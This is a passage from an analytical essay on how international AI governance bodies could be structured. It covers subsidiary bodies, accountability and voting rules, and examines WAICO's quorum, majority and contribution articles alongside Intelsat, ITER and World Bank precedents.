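# Voting rules, subsidiary bodies and accountability in international AI organisations

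## What councils, subsidiary bodies and protocols are

An international organisation is a standing body that states set up, usually by treaty, to do joint work such as inspecting nuclear sites or agreeing standards for air travel. The member states generally take the main decisions in a council. Smaller bodies below the council do much of the work, and they may have their own staff, budgets and votes. How much freedom these bodies should have is an old question in international law, and it now arises for artificial intelligence (AI).

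In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, July 2026), Jianyun Huang, a researcher in international law at Sun Yat-sen University, proposed a world AI organisation with two specialised bodies under it. A Compute Resource Consortium would handle shared computing power, and a Frontier Model Evaluation Facility would test the most advanced AI models. Each would have its own protocol, here meaning the legal text that gives a body its mandate, members, budget and voting rules. The voting rules would differ to suit each body's task, but both bodies would "remain accountable to the governing council".

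The last condition is the difficult one. Suppose ten states pay for the computers, and the consortium's protocol gives them votes in proportion to what they pay, while every state has one vote in the council. If the council wants to give computing time to poorer members and the consortium votes against it, somebody must have written rules in advance to determine whose decision stands. Huang's post does not discuss those rules.

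### Councils, secretariats and the bodies below them

*How We Apply the Coding Scheme*, a chapter from a project that measured the authority of 76 international organisations, describes the usual organs of an international organisation. An assembly of all the members makes general rules and takes the final decisions on membership and changes to the founding treaty. An executive, often called a council or board, carries out the assembly's decisions, drafts the budget and supervises the work. A permanent secretariat of international civil servants prepares meetings and gathers information. Many organisations also have a court or panel for disputes, though 27 of the 76 had no independent one in 2010.

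Few organisations match this plan exactly. Ten in the sample had a single body that acted as both legislator and executive. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded by signing an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, has only a Council and a Secretariat (Magliveras, 2026). "Governing council" therefore means here the body of member states that takes the main decisions, whether or not a larger assembly is above it.

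The simplest way for a council to control a secretariat is to hire and fire its head. Under *Article III* of one draft AI treaty, an executive council would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall that person. The Director-General could create and disband technical divisions, such as one for tracking chips. Such a division is part of the secretariat and has no member states or votes. A subsidiary body has more standing. It does part of the organisation's work and answers to one of the main organs, but it commonly has its own members and rules of procedure.

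A council can create a subsidiary body by passing a decision. The Executive Council of the Centre for Agricultural Bioscience International created the centre's Governing Board by resolution in 1990, and no state had to ratify a new treaty. The board oversees the centre's programmes and guides its managers on strategy, and six of its nine members sit as private individuals. A council can normally change or abolish such a body by passing another resolution.

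A separate treaty gives a body a firmer legal basis. The European Commission for the Control of Foot-and-Mouth Disease works within the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN's agency for farming and food, but it has its own list of members and its own constitution, in force since 1954. In April 2022 the commission approved changes to that constitution, which then needed the consent of the FAO's Council to take effect, according to FAO's *Amendments to the Constitution of the European Commission for the Control of Foot-and-Mouth Disease*. Both the commission's members and its parent organisation therefore have a say over the text.

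Lower bodies can in effect even block the one above them, as in the World Intellectual Property Organization. States established it in its present form in 1967, above two treaty unions from 1883 and 1886, and each union kept its own assembly and executive. The organisation's overall conference can amend the constitution by a simple majority, but only after the assemblies of both unions have passed the amendment by a three-quarters majority.

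The word "protocol" is therefore ambiguous. In treaty law, a protocol is an agreement attached to an earlier treaty, and each state normally has to consent to it separately. Huang seems to mean this kind, since he recommends a framework convention followed by protocols so that obligations can grow as agreement grows. But a council could also adopt a text by its own decision and call it a protocol. Huang does not specify who would have to approve the protocols of the two AI bodies, and much of the council's later power over them depends on this.

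### Delegation, pooling and accountability

In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) distinguish two ways states can give up control. States delegate when they conditionally grant some of their authority to a body independent of them, typically a secretariat. They pool authority when they make decisions jointly. Pooling goes furthest when a majority can make decisions that bind the outvoted states and take effect without each state ratifying them. Governments that delegate risk the independent body pursuing its own agenda, while those that pool risk being outvoted.

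Hooghe and Marks scored 72 organisations on both scales for 2010 and found almost no correlation between them (r = 0.02). The International Maritime Organization pools a lot, since its Assembly and Council decide by simple majority, but its staff of about 300 mostly provides secretarial support. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, by contrast, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to court, but the governments keep their vetoes. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation scores zero on both scales.

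Hooghe and Marks's main finding, which bears directly on Huang's design, is that organisations with a broad range of policies tend to delegate more but pool less. They argue that a broad agenda is more likely to touch something politically sensitive at home, so governments keep the veto. If that is right, a government that insists on a veto in a council with a wide AI mandate might still accept majority votes in a body that only allots computer time. This would be an argument for letting each body have its own voting rule. It is an extrapolation, though, because the data compare whole organisations, not the bodies inside one. A narrow task can also be sensitive, as testing another country's most advanced AI model surely is.

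A computing consortium that governments run themselves would not count as an independent body in Hooghe and Marks's sense. But delegation can also mean handing any task or decision-making power to another body, and this wider meaning is more useful for subsidiary bodies. In this sense, the council delegates to the consortium, whose members then pool authority among themselves, so the risks of both delegation and pooling are present.

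Accountability is the usual remedy, but almost any contact between two bodies can pass for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the evaluation facility, the forum would be the council. An annual report that the council merely receives would not meet this definition, because the facility would not be questioned and could not face consequences.

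Accountability also depends on who has the right to demand it. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish accountability to those who entrusted an actor with power from accountability to those its actions affect. The council entrusted the facility with power, while the companies whose models it tests, states outside the organisation and the public are affected by what it does. A facility could fully satisfy its council without giving any of these others a hearing. Grant and Keohane also point out that accountability requires general acceptance of the standards that apply. The council and the facility therefore need some agreement on what makes a good evaluation of an AI model before the council can fault a bad one.

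### The vocabulary of voting

Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024) found in *Voting rights in treaties* that treaties typically give each member state one vote. The main exception is for regional bodies such as the European Union, which may cast votes in place of their member states. The European Union's *Art. 25 Right to vote* (2025) reproduces such a clause from the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement.

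Several examples below come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Its author calls this research note rough and drew partly on conversations with language models, but the rules taken from it here are well known.

- A quorum is the number of members that must be present for a vote to be valid. WAICO's Council needs two-thirds of its members, which would be 20 if all 29 original signatories joined.
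- "Present and voting" limits the count to members who are in the room and cast a vote. If WAICO's members cannot agree, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, so with 20 states in the room and all of them voting, 14 are enough. (Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which falls just short of two-thirds.) In usual UN practice an abstention does not count as a vote, and each one can lower the number needed.
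- Consensus means that a decision passes because no member formally objects. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation takes all its decisions this way. Unanimity is stricter in form, since it requires the members to vote in favour.
- A qualified majority is any required majority larger than half. The budget committee of Europe's Unified Patent Court normally decides by simple majority but needs three-quarters to adopt the budget, under the rules in EPO's *Institutional Provisions*.
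- Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF) a country's votes depend mainly on its quota, which reflects the size of its economy.
- A double majority requires two majorities at once. The Council of the European Union can pass most laws with 55% of the member states, provided they represent 65% of the population.

Choosing among these rules involves a trade-off, which Forethought takes from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes. Requiring a larger majority slows the organisation down because more states must agree, but it also means that fewer states can be outvoted.

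### Why states delegate, and what they fear

Expertise is the most obvious reason to delegate. A founding treaty cannot foresee every case, as Hooghe and Marks note, so states set up independent bodies to fill in the details, supply expert information or monitor whether members comply. Diplomats in a council cannot judge for themselves whether a test of an AI model was sound.

Speed and cost are also reasons to create separate bodies. Huang suggests project bodies for cases where permanent institutions are "too slow, rigid, or costly", and compares frontier AI research with particle physics and space exploration, which need more money and equipment than any single state can provide. A separate body is also useful when only some members want to take part. The foot-and-mouth commission, for example, lets mainly European governments act on a European problem without waiting for the rest of the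 FAO.

But states also fear losing control, either to officials with their own agenda or to a majority of other states. One common safeguard is the reserved power, a decision that the governing council may not delegate to a subsidiary body. Approving the budget and amending the founding treaty are natural candidates.

States also fear that a few countries or companies will capture AI governance. At the Shanghai conference that followed WAICO's signing, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. This fear is in tension with the case for small, willing groups. A consortium of states that are ready to pay can start quickly because it excludes the others, which gives those states reason to worry about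 capture.

### The AI bodies that already exist

International work on AI is already spread over several bodies, most of which can only discuss or recommend.

- WAICO is to promote cooperation on civilian AI and needs three ratifications to come into being, of which China supplied one on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).
- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is an expert body whose terms of reference the General Assembly set in August 2025.
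- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion that held its first session in July 2026.
- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2024.
- The Global Partnership on AI, which has published expert reports on responsible AI, grew out of a 2018 plan by France and Canada for a scientific panel like the one on climate change.
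- The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, runs the AI for Good initiative, whose outputs are not binding.
- The Hiroshima Process is an effort on AI by the Group of Seven (G7) large democracies, and Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, counted it among the early intergovernmental initiatives in the field.
- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, concluded a framework convention on AI in 2024, which no state had ratified by August 2026 according to Magliveras.

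The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies and leaves open whether they should decide by consensus or simple majority.

There are four competing views of how to build such an organisation. The first would give every state an equal vote in a single council that stays in charge of all the bodies below it. WAICO comes closest to this in practice. The second would tie votes to contributions and give the leading powers vetoes, since they may not join otherwise. The third, Huang's approach, gives separate bodies their own members and voting rules but keeps them all under one council. The fourth would give technical work to expert bodies with some independence from governments. The UN has begun to do something similar with its scientific panel.

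## Equal votes under one council: the World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is the closest thing to a working example of equal votes under a single council. In late November 2026 it still appeared to need one more ratification to exist in law, but the main provisions of its founding treaty (the Agreement) are public.

### The argument from sovereign equality

States are equal in law whatever their size or wealth, and the UN Charter makes this "sovereign equality" the first principle of the UN. One vote per state seems to follow fairly directly, because if no state is subject to another, none has a better claim to set shared rules. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the Agreement ties WAICO to the purposes of the Charter and to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy.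 Equal votes are also the usual rule in treaties, so on this view anyone who wants unequal votes has to explain why AI should be an exception.

The argument for equal votes also rests on bargaining power. Most states have no company that trains leading AI models and no factory that makes advanced chips, so they have little to withhold when they negotiate with states that do. A vote is one of their few sources of influence. If votes were allocated by money or AI capability, the states that already shape the technology through their companies would also run the organisation.

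Supporters usually put this in terms of the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Xinhua reported that Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to these countries' call. The Chinese government had given the same reason a month before the signing and spoke of bridging the "digital and intelligent divide", according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), six of whose members signed, similarly said in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that the rules for AI should also reflect the interests of countries still building up their digital capacity.

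In these statements, the speakers directly support wide membership but don't defend a particular voting rule. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", but nearly every country has a seat at the IMF, where votes are very unequal. The case for equal voting also requires the premise that a seat with a small vote is worth little. That is plausible for poor states, but it still needs an argument.

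Critics have also long complained that equal votes for states give people unequal representation. China has about 1.4 billion inhabitants and Dominica, another signatory, about 70,000, yet each would have one vote. Supporters can reply that treaties bind states, not populations. They could add that votes by population would give China roughly two-fifths of the total among the signatories, which critics of Chinese influence would not want.

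The bargaining argument is more limited than it first seems, because a vote gives leverage only over states inside the organisation. The United States did not sign the treaty, so Kenya's vote in Shanghai gives it a say over what WAICO does with Chinese technology but not over American laboratories. At a UN dialogue the week before the signing, the United States had argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which drew on Reuters.

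### Purposes, organs and subsidiary bodies: Articles 2, 3, 5 and 6

The account below of the Agreement's articles relies mainly on an August 2026 commentary by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean.

Article 2 sets out four purposes, as Magliveras summarises them: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to expand cooperation in a fair and open environment, to narrow the AI divide, and to address AI's risks together. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists what it may do:

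- run a platform that matches members who need AI products and services with members who can supply them
- help members build up their AI skills and capacity
- align national strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- encourage joint research and open-source development
- promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organisations.

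The list does not include a shared computing centre or a laboratory for testing advanced models, so Huang's two bodies are possible additions to WAICO that states have not signed up to. Most of the listed functions, such as aligning standards or sharing good practice, also do not oblige members to do anything. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might nonetheless produce "legally binding principles and guidelines" without a new treaty. That would be a large power, and none of the listed functions clearly provides it.

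The effect of equal votes depends largely on whether Council decisions bind members. A government that loses a vote on a recommendation can ignore it. If the Council could bind outvoted members, WAICO would be pooling authority in the strongest sense, and equal votes would let a group of small states impose duties on large ones. The annual contribution, which the Council sets, is the clearest case in the Agreement of a decision that costs an outvoted member something.

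Article 5(1) creates only two organs, the Council and the Secretariat. Under Article 6(1), the Council makes the decisions. Its annual plenary session elects a Chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China. There is no smaller executive board between the two organs, and no court.

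This very flat design appeals to those who favour equal votes, because an executive board would have fewer seats than the organisation has members and would exclude some states from shaping the budget. But a plenary of several dozen governments is badly suited to close supervision, particularly if it meets once a year. In practice, somebody else will have to follow the work between sessions, which could be the Secretariat or a smaller body set up by the Council.

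Articles 5(3) and 6(1) allow the Council to establish subsidiary bodies as necessary. According to SESEC, it may also set up working groups and grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. The Council could presumably change or abolish any of these bodies by a further decision. This would give it firm control on paper, but its control in practice would depend on how many votes a decision requires.

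### Quorum and majority: Article 7

Article 7 requires a two-thirds quorum and a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Members may vote only if they cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted".

The numbers depend on how many states have ratified, because a state that has only signed is not yet a member. In the table below, fractions are rounded up to a whole state, and every state present is assumed to vote for or against. The last column also gives the number of states that could prevent a vote by staying away, which would leave the meeting without a quorum.

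| Member states | Quorum | Votes to pass with a bare quorum | Votes to pass if all members vote | Votes to block if all members vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

With a bare quorum, 14 votes would decide for 29 members and 18 would decide for 38. Both are fewer than half the membership, so a minority can decide for everyone despite a two-thirds rule that appears to protect minorities.

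Abstentions can lower the bar further. If 26 of 38 members attend and eight of them abstain, only 18 votes count and 12 are enough. This assumes that WAICO follows the usual UN practice of not counting abstentions as votes, which its rules of procedure would need to confirm.

With three members, the Council's quorum is two. If both states present vote, both must vote in favour, because two-thirds of two is 1.33. One vote is enough only if the other state abstains and abstentions do not count as votes. Magliveras warns that a single vote could carry a decision, which would turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement. The more realistic worry seems to be that all three members attend and two of them outvote the third every time.

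While the Council seeks consensus, a lone objector can slow a decision down, but the objection has little force without allies because everyone knows that a vote comes next. In a full Council of 38, a group of 13 can defeat any draft. SESEC's list of signatories includes 13 African states, so the African group could block any proposal if it stayed united. Asian and African states together have 29 votes on the same list, three more than they would need to pass a proposal. China has one vote and would need 25 others.

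The case for equal votes looks strongest here, because a group of African states with little AI industry would be unlikely to hold a veto under any rule that weighted votes by money or computing power.

The two-thirds rule can also weaken members' control over subsidiary bodies. Suppose that 18 states create a body at a thinly attended session, and most members later regret it. At a full session, they would need 26 votes to abolish the body or rewrite its mandate, so 13 states that benefit from it could stop them. If the body's mandate instead expired unless the Council renewed it, 13 states could end the body by blocking renewal.

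### Contributions, donors and withdrawal: Articles 9 and 17

Under Article 9, the Council sets each member's annual contribution on an agreed scale. The scale is based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail, and may also reflect a member's economic development and capacity to pay. The UPU has ten classes, plus one more for the least developed countries.

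Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model. Convenience may be one attraction, since nearly every state already belongs to the UPU and so already has a contribution class. WAICO borrows the UPU's scale of contributions rather than its cooperatives, which are subsidiary bodies that members finance in exchange for services.

A state in a high class pays many times more than one in the lowest class, but this does not change how many votes it has. Supporters of equal votes would see this as the purpose of the arrangement. But it gives large payers a reason to seek influence in other ways, and Article 9 gives them some opportunities to do so.

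WAICO may take money from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other entities, in addition to what members owe. Magliveras presumes that "governments" means those of non-members. The Council must approve each contribution, which must not prejudice, restrict, distort or alter the organisation's purposes, objectives or functions. WAICO may also earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services to members and outsiders.

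The first condition gives members, through their equal votes, some control over donors, because a gift needs the same majority as any other decision. The second is weaker than it looks, because Article 3 is so broad that almost any gift connected with AI would fit it. For example, a company might offer free computing time for a training programme on condition that the trainees use its models. Training people is one of WAICO's functions, so the gift would not obviously distort anything, but it would shape which technology officials learned to use. A Council of poor states would have to vote on whether to refuse something many of them want.

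A member that keeps losing votes can withdraw as a last resort. Article 17 requires written notice at least one year before the exit date, and the departing state must still settle what it owes, including its contributions. All members have the same right to leave, but some have much more leverage when they threaten to do so. WAICO would lose a vote and a small payment if Lesotho left, but its host and probably its largest source of funds if China did. Equal votes don't correct this imbalance, and the other members would have it in mind in any serious dispute.

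### Signatures and ratifications: Articles 10 and 15

Article 10 opens membership to all states without further criteria, though the Council approves applications. After the original 29 signatories, Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Viet Nam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These eight brought the total to 37. On 9 November, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the number of founding members at 38, Xinhua reported.

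Of the first 37 states, SESEC places 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It also cites a Chinese exchange centre's estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. This seems generous, since their share of the world's population is nearer two-fifths by ordinary figures. Magliveras thinks the promoters are not much concerned with Western states, and that some governments will never join because they already have binding rules of their own, as the EU does.

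"Founding member" is a political title at this stage. Signing shows that a government intends to join, but only ratification binds it. Article 15 requires just three ratifications, which lets the organisation start early. China ratified on 6 November through a one-sentence decision by its legislature, which Beijing Daily (2026) published.

Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then signed a decree accepting the Agreement, and the government published the decree on 18 November, according to the Russian news site Vesti (2026). Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. The decree instructs Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, as Sputnik (2026) also reported. Once China receives that notice, Russia should count as the second of the three.

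The three-member Council may therefore exist soon, with China and Russia as two of its members. If they voted together, they would have a two-thirds majority regardless of the third state's vote. Magliveras presumes that the organisers hope all the signatories will ratify almost simultaneously, with many other states following soon after. If that happens, the problem disappears within months. If the other signatories take years, as is common with treaties, a very small group could make the early decisions for an organisation presented as having 38 members.

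### What later rules have to settle

Early decisions matter more than usual at WAICO because the Agreement leaves so much to them. It does not detail the Chairperson's authority, and Magliveras presumes that the Council's rules of procedure will do so. Somebody must also judge when the members have exhausted every effort at consensus, which in most organisations is the chair's job. The financial regulations, which the Council also adopts, will have to specify how the UPU classes translate into payments.

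These rules should also cover delegates' credentials. Schouten and colleagues found that treaties differ on who may cast a vote. Some require a state to have an accredited representative present, and a few say that one representative may vote for only one state. If WAICO allowed one delegate to act for several absent governments, a few people could make up the quorum, and small states that could not afford to send a delegation might hand their votes to a larger neighbour.

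The largest gap concerns subsidiary bodies. Neither Magliveras nor SESEC mentions any provision beyond the Council's power to create them. On their accounts, at least five things remain open:

- whether every member state may sit on a subsidiary body, or only some
- whether its members vote equally, and with what majority
- how often it reports to the Council and what the Council may do with the report
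- whether it may accept money directly from a donor
- whether the Council can overturn its decisions, or only abolish it.

The Council could fill the gap with one general rule, as the UN General Assembly does. Under the Assembly's rule, subsidiary organs follow the procedure of its committees unless the Assembly or the organ itself decides otherwise. The Council could also write separate terms for each body. Either way the Council decides, so equal votes in the Council do not guarantee equal votes in its subsidiary bodies. Two-thirds of the Council could create a computing body in which members vote according to what they pay. Some supporters of sovereign equality would see that as a betrayal of the principle, while others might accept it as long as a council of equals had chosen it and could undo it.

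Reporting is probably the more urgent item. A plenary session of 38 governments, each with a few minutes to speak, has neither the time nor the knowledge to question a body properly about its annual report. And a Council that can only abolish a body will rarely do so, since abolition is too drastic for an ordinary mistake. The Agreement allows the Council to write better rules but does not require it to.

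The first states to ratify therefore have an advantage, even though members have equal votes. They can adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the terms of the first subsidiary bodies with two votes out of three, while states that join later will need a two-thirds majority to change them. A government that cares how these bodies work has a good reason to ratify soon.

### Whether the host would dominate

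The most common objection to WAICO is that China will run it whatever the voting rule. Magliveras calls it "a project devised and so far executed by one state", and mentions suggestions that China will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN. SESEC compares WAICO's pattern to that of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure finance abroad, and leaves open whether this will lead to real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

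The objection rests on advantages China has outside the voting. China hosts the headquarters, which makes it easier to second staff and meet with the Secretariat. It will probably contribute more money than any other member, though the Council has yet to set the scale of contributions. Most importantly, it is by far the largest supplier of AI in the group. Its core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about 175 billion US dollars) in 2025, according to Xinhua, and it had more than 6,200 AI companies. SESEC notes that most other members have limited technological capabilities. WAICO's platform will match members who need AI with members who can supply it. Much of that supply will be Chinese, and technical standards tend to follow the equipment people already use.

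An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said, a little warily, that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that others are leaving behind, and that it had been making inroads in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI capacity. Voting rules do not measure this kind of influence. A government that depends on Chinese models and training may vote with China without being asked.

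China has replied mostly by stressing the organisation's openness and purpose. Guo said that it would work by joint consultation and concentrate on practical cooperation with the Global South, so that all countries share in the benefits of AI, and that China hoped more countries would join. Guo also said that China had shown its sincerity by ratifying first. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI. China's reply is a rather weak answer to the objection, because it describes China's intentions, and the critics' point is that these may change.

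The Agreement itself provides a better defence. China cannot pass anything in a full Council without the votes of 25 other states, and 13 states can block anything it proposes. Outside donations need Council approval, and any member can leave with a year's notice. According to TNW, analysts describe WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the G7 process. Supporters can also point out that most WAICO members have no vote in either, and a state in that position may reasonably prefer an equal vote in an organisation with one very influential member to no vote at all.

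This defence answers the fear that China will force decisions through, at least once membership is well above three, but it works less well against influence over what reaches the Council. If Chinese experts draft a technical standard in a working group and the Secretariat in Shanghai recommends it, 37 other governments may be free to reject it but lack the engineers to explain why they should. To guard against this, they would need a say in who sits on the working group and who writes its drafts, and the Agreement leaves both to rules that the Council has not yet adopted.

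## Votes by contribution and vetoes for leading powers

The United States did not join the Shanghai organisation, which gives its members equal votes. People who favour unequal votes think this was predictable, because a leading power has little reason to accept one vote in 38. They would either weight votes by contribution or give a few members vetoes.

### Why leading powers want more than one vote

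A country with no chip factories or leading AI models loses little if a majority votes to restrict them. The United States or China could lose an industry and perhaps a military advantage, and either can avoid that risk by not joining. An organisation without them would have no authority over the states whose conduct matters most.

Forethought's overview of voting structures cites the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, as a body that failed to bring in the United States without weighted votes. In 1994 other states revised the mining rules to meet American objections and reserved the United States a council seat. Even so, the US Senate has still not approved the treaty. Favourable voting terms may be necessary to bring in a great power, but they are not always enough.

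The difficulty of enforcing rules against leading powers is another argument for giving them more say. If two-thirds of an organisation's members adopted a limit on AI training that the United States and China rejected, the majority would have no practical way to enforce it in American or Chinese data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore want decision-making power to reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

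Under weighted voting, small states have less say over rules they still have to carry out. Forethought's overview lists lower compliance among the disadvantages of weighted voting, along with a higher risk that powerful members exploit the others. Lower compliance is tolerable in a development bank, where a dissatisfied member can borrow less, but it is more serious in a treaty that bans something everywhere.

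After the Second World War, only about 20% of intergovernmental organisations used weighted voting, mostly development banks and bodies that managed commodity trade. Some states accept small shares of the vote in such organisations. Britain and the Netherlands, for example, joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with roughly 3% and 1%.

### Intelsat: votes in proportion to use

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 under interim agreements. Members received votes according to their expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on the combined share of new members meant its share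 could never fall below 50.5%.

The United States could therefore block any decision, but to pass fourteen kinds of important decision it needed an additional 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so it needed some European support. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the additional share required fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Europe could therefore delay a launch for 60 days but could not stop it if Canada, Japan and Australia all sided with the United States.

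The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) contains the permanent rules, which took effect in 1973. Each member's investment share equalled its percentage of all use of the satellites, subject to a small minimum. Members supplied capital in proportion to their shares, and each member's votes on the Board of Governors were based on the part of its share that came from ordinary public services, such as international telephone calls. A member that used the system more therefore usually paid more and had more votes.

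No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. If the United States had been entitled to 52% on a board of 20, it would have cast 40%, and each of the other 19 governors would have gained about 0.6 percentage points.

The board had to seek unanimity on matters of substance. If it failed, a proposal could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors supported it, and together they had at least two-thirds of all votes
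- all the governors except three supported it, however few votes they had.

The minimum of four governors prevented two or three heavy users from running the organisation by themselves, and the "all but three" alternative prevented one heavy user from blocking everyone else. The United States had given up a guaranteed veto for a weaker power to block. On a board of 20, it needed three allies to be sure of stopping a proposal, even with 40% of the votes.

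Members with small shares also had some protection. They could combine their shares to qualify for a governor, and up to five regional groups of at least five members could each have a governor regardless of their shares.

Intelsat's board sat below an Assembly in which every state had one vote. The treaty made the Assembly the principal organ, but it also barred each organ from interfering with the powers of another. The Assembly could make recommendations on general policy, but it could not overturn a board decision on which satellite to buy. A computing consortium with weighted voting could copy most of the design of Intelsat's board, but it would have to leave out the clause on interference if it were to be placed under a council whose members had equal votes.

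Intelsat sold its business in 2001, after losing some of it to competitors. An intergovernmental body remained to supervise the new company. The amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) gives each state one vote in that body's assembly and does not provide for a weighted board. The states dropped weighted votes once they no longer owned satellites together. This suggests that the weighting was tied to the investment and would be harder to justify in a body that only wrote standards.

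The history doesn't fully support the claim that leading powers join only if they get the votes they want. The United States had the technology to go ahead alone, and its allies put no substantial pressure on it to share. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. The Americans did insist on weighted votes, and they kept the UN out of the talks partly because they expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. But they accepted a later renegotiation that they knew would reduce their share.

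Forethought acknowledges two relevant differences between AI and satellites. AI's military uses are more important, so the United States may be less willing to share it. But the United States also depends more on its allies, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips. That gives the allies more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964.

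### ITER: a large share without control

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. All seven still met in its council in November 2025 (ITER, 2025), so ITER is a useful precedent for an AI body that would have to include rivals. Europe bears 45.6% of the construction costs and the other six members share the rest equally, according to ITER's figures.

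The founding treaty, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), reserves the most sensitive matters for unanimity. They include:

- appointing the Director-General and deciding the main management structure
- setting the total budget and changing how members share the costs
- admitting new members and recommending amendments
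- taking loans
- adopting the system of weighted votes itself.

ITER's members must try to reach consensus on everything else before voting, with weights that reflect their contributions. These decisions include the creation of subsidiary bodies and the annual budget, as long as the budget stays within the total that all members have approved. Members evidently cared more about keeping a veto over their long-term bill than over the council's choice of committees.

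The treaty left the voting weights to the council's rules of procedure. Under the draft rules described in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), Europe would have three votes during construction and each of the other six members would have one, and a decision would need six of the nine votes. Europe would therefore pay close to half the costs but cast only a third of the votes. (Forethought's overview gives Europe's voting share as 45%, but that is its share of the costs.) The other six members could outvote Europe if they all agreed.

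Once the reactor is running, the draft gives Europe six votes out of 20, Japan and the United States three each, and the remaining four members two each. A decision needs 11 votes from at least four members. Europe, Japan and the United States would together have 12 votes but would still need a fourth member's support. The Commission said it aimed to respect contributions without letting one member dominate.

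Europe has one veto of its own, over Council decisions on health, safety and licensing, because the reactor is on French soil and must comply with French law. A country that hosted shared AI computers might reasonably ask for a similar veto over site safety, which would be much narrower than a veto over who may use the machines.

### The World Bank: basic votes plus shares

According to Forethought's overview, the World Bank's main lending arm divides about 5% of its votes equally among its members and allocates the rest by how much of the bank's capital each member holds. With nearly 190 members, each country's equal share, called its basic votes, is less than 0.03% of the total. Basic votes therefore keep the smallest members from having almost no vote at all but give them little influence.

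At the World Bank, a simple majority of votes decides most questions. Increasing the capital takes 75% of the votes and amending the founding articles takes 85%, so the United States, with roughly 16%, can block an amendment alone. The directors rarely vote formally, but they negotiate knowing who would win a vote.

The bank also shows how weights can go out of date. Forethought quotes a critic who accepts that tying votes to shares made sense at the founding, when shares were close to what members paid, but thinks that some large shareholders, above all the United States, now have influence out of proportion to their costs. Intelsat largely avoided this problem because its shares followed current use. An AI body that fixed its weights by each member's share of chips or leading models in a single year would probably look unfair within a few years, and the members with too many votes would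 be well placed to resist a correction.

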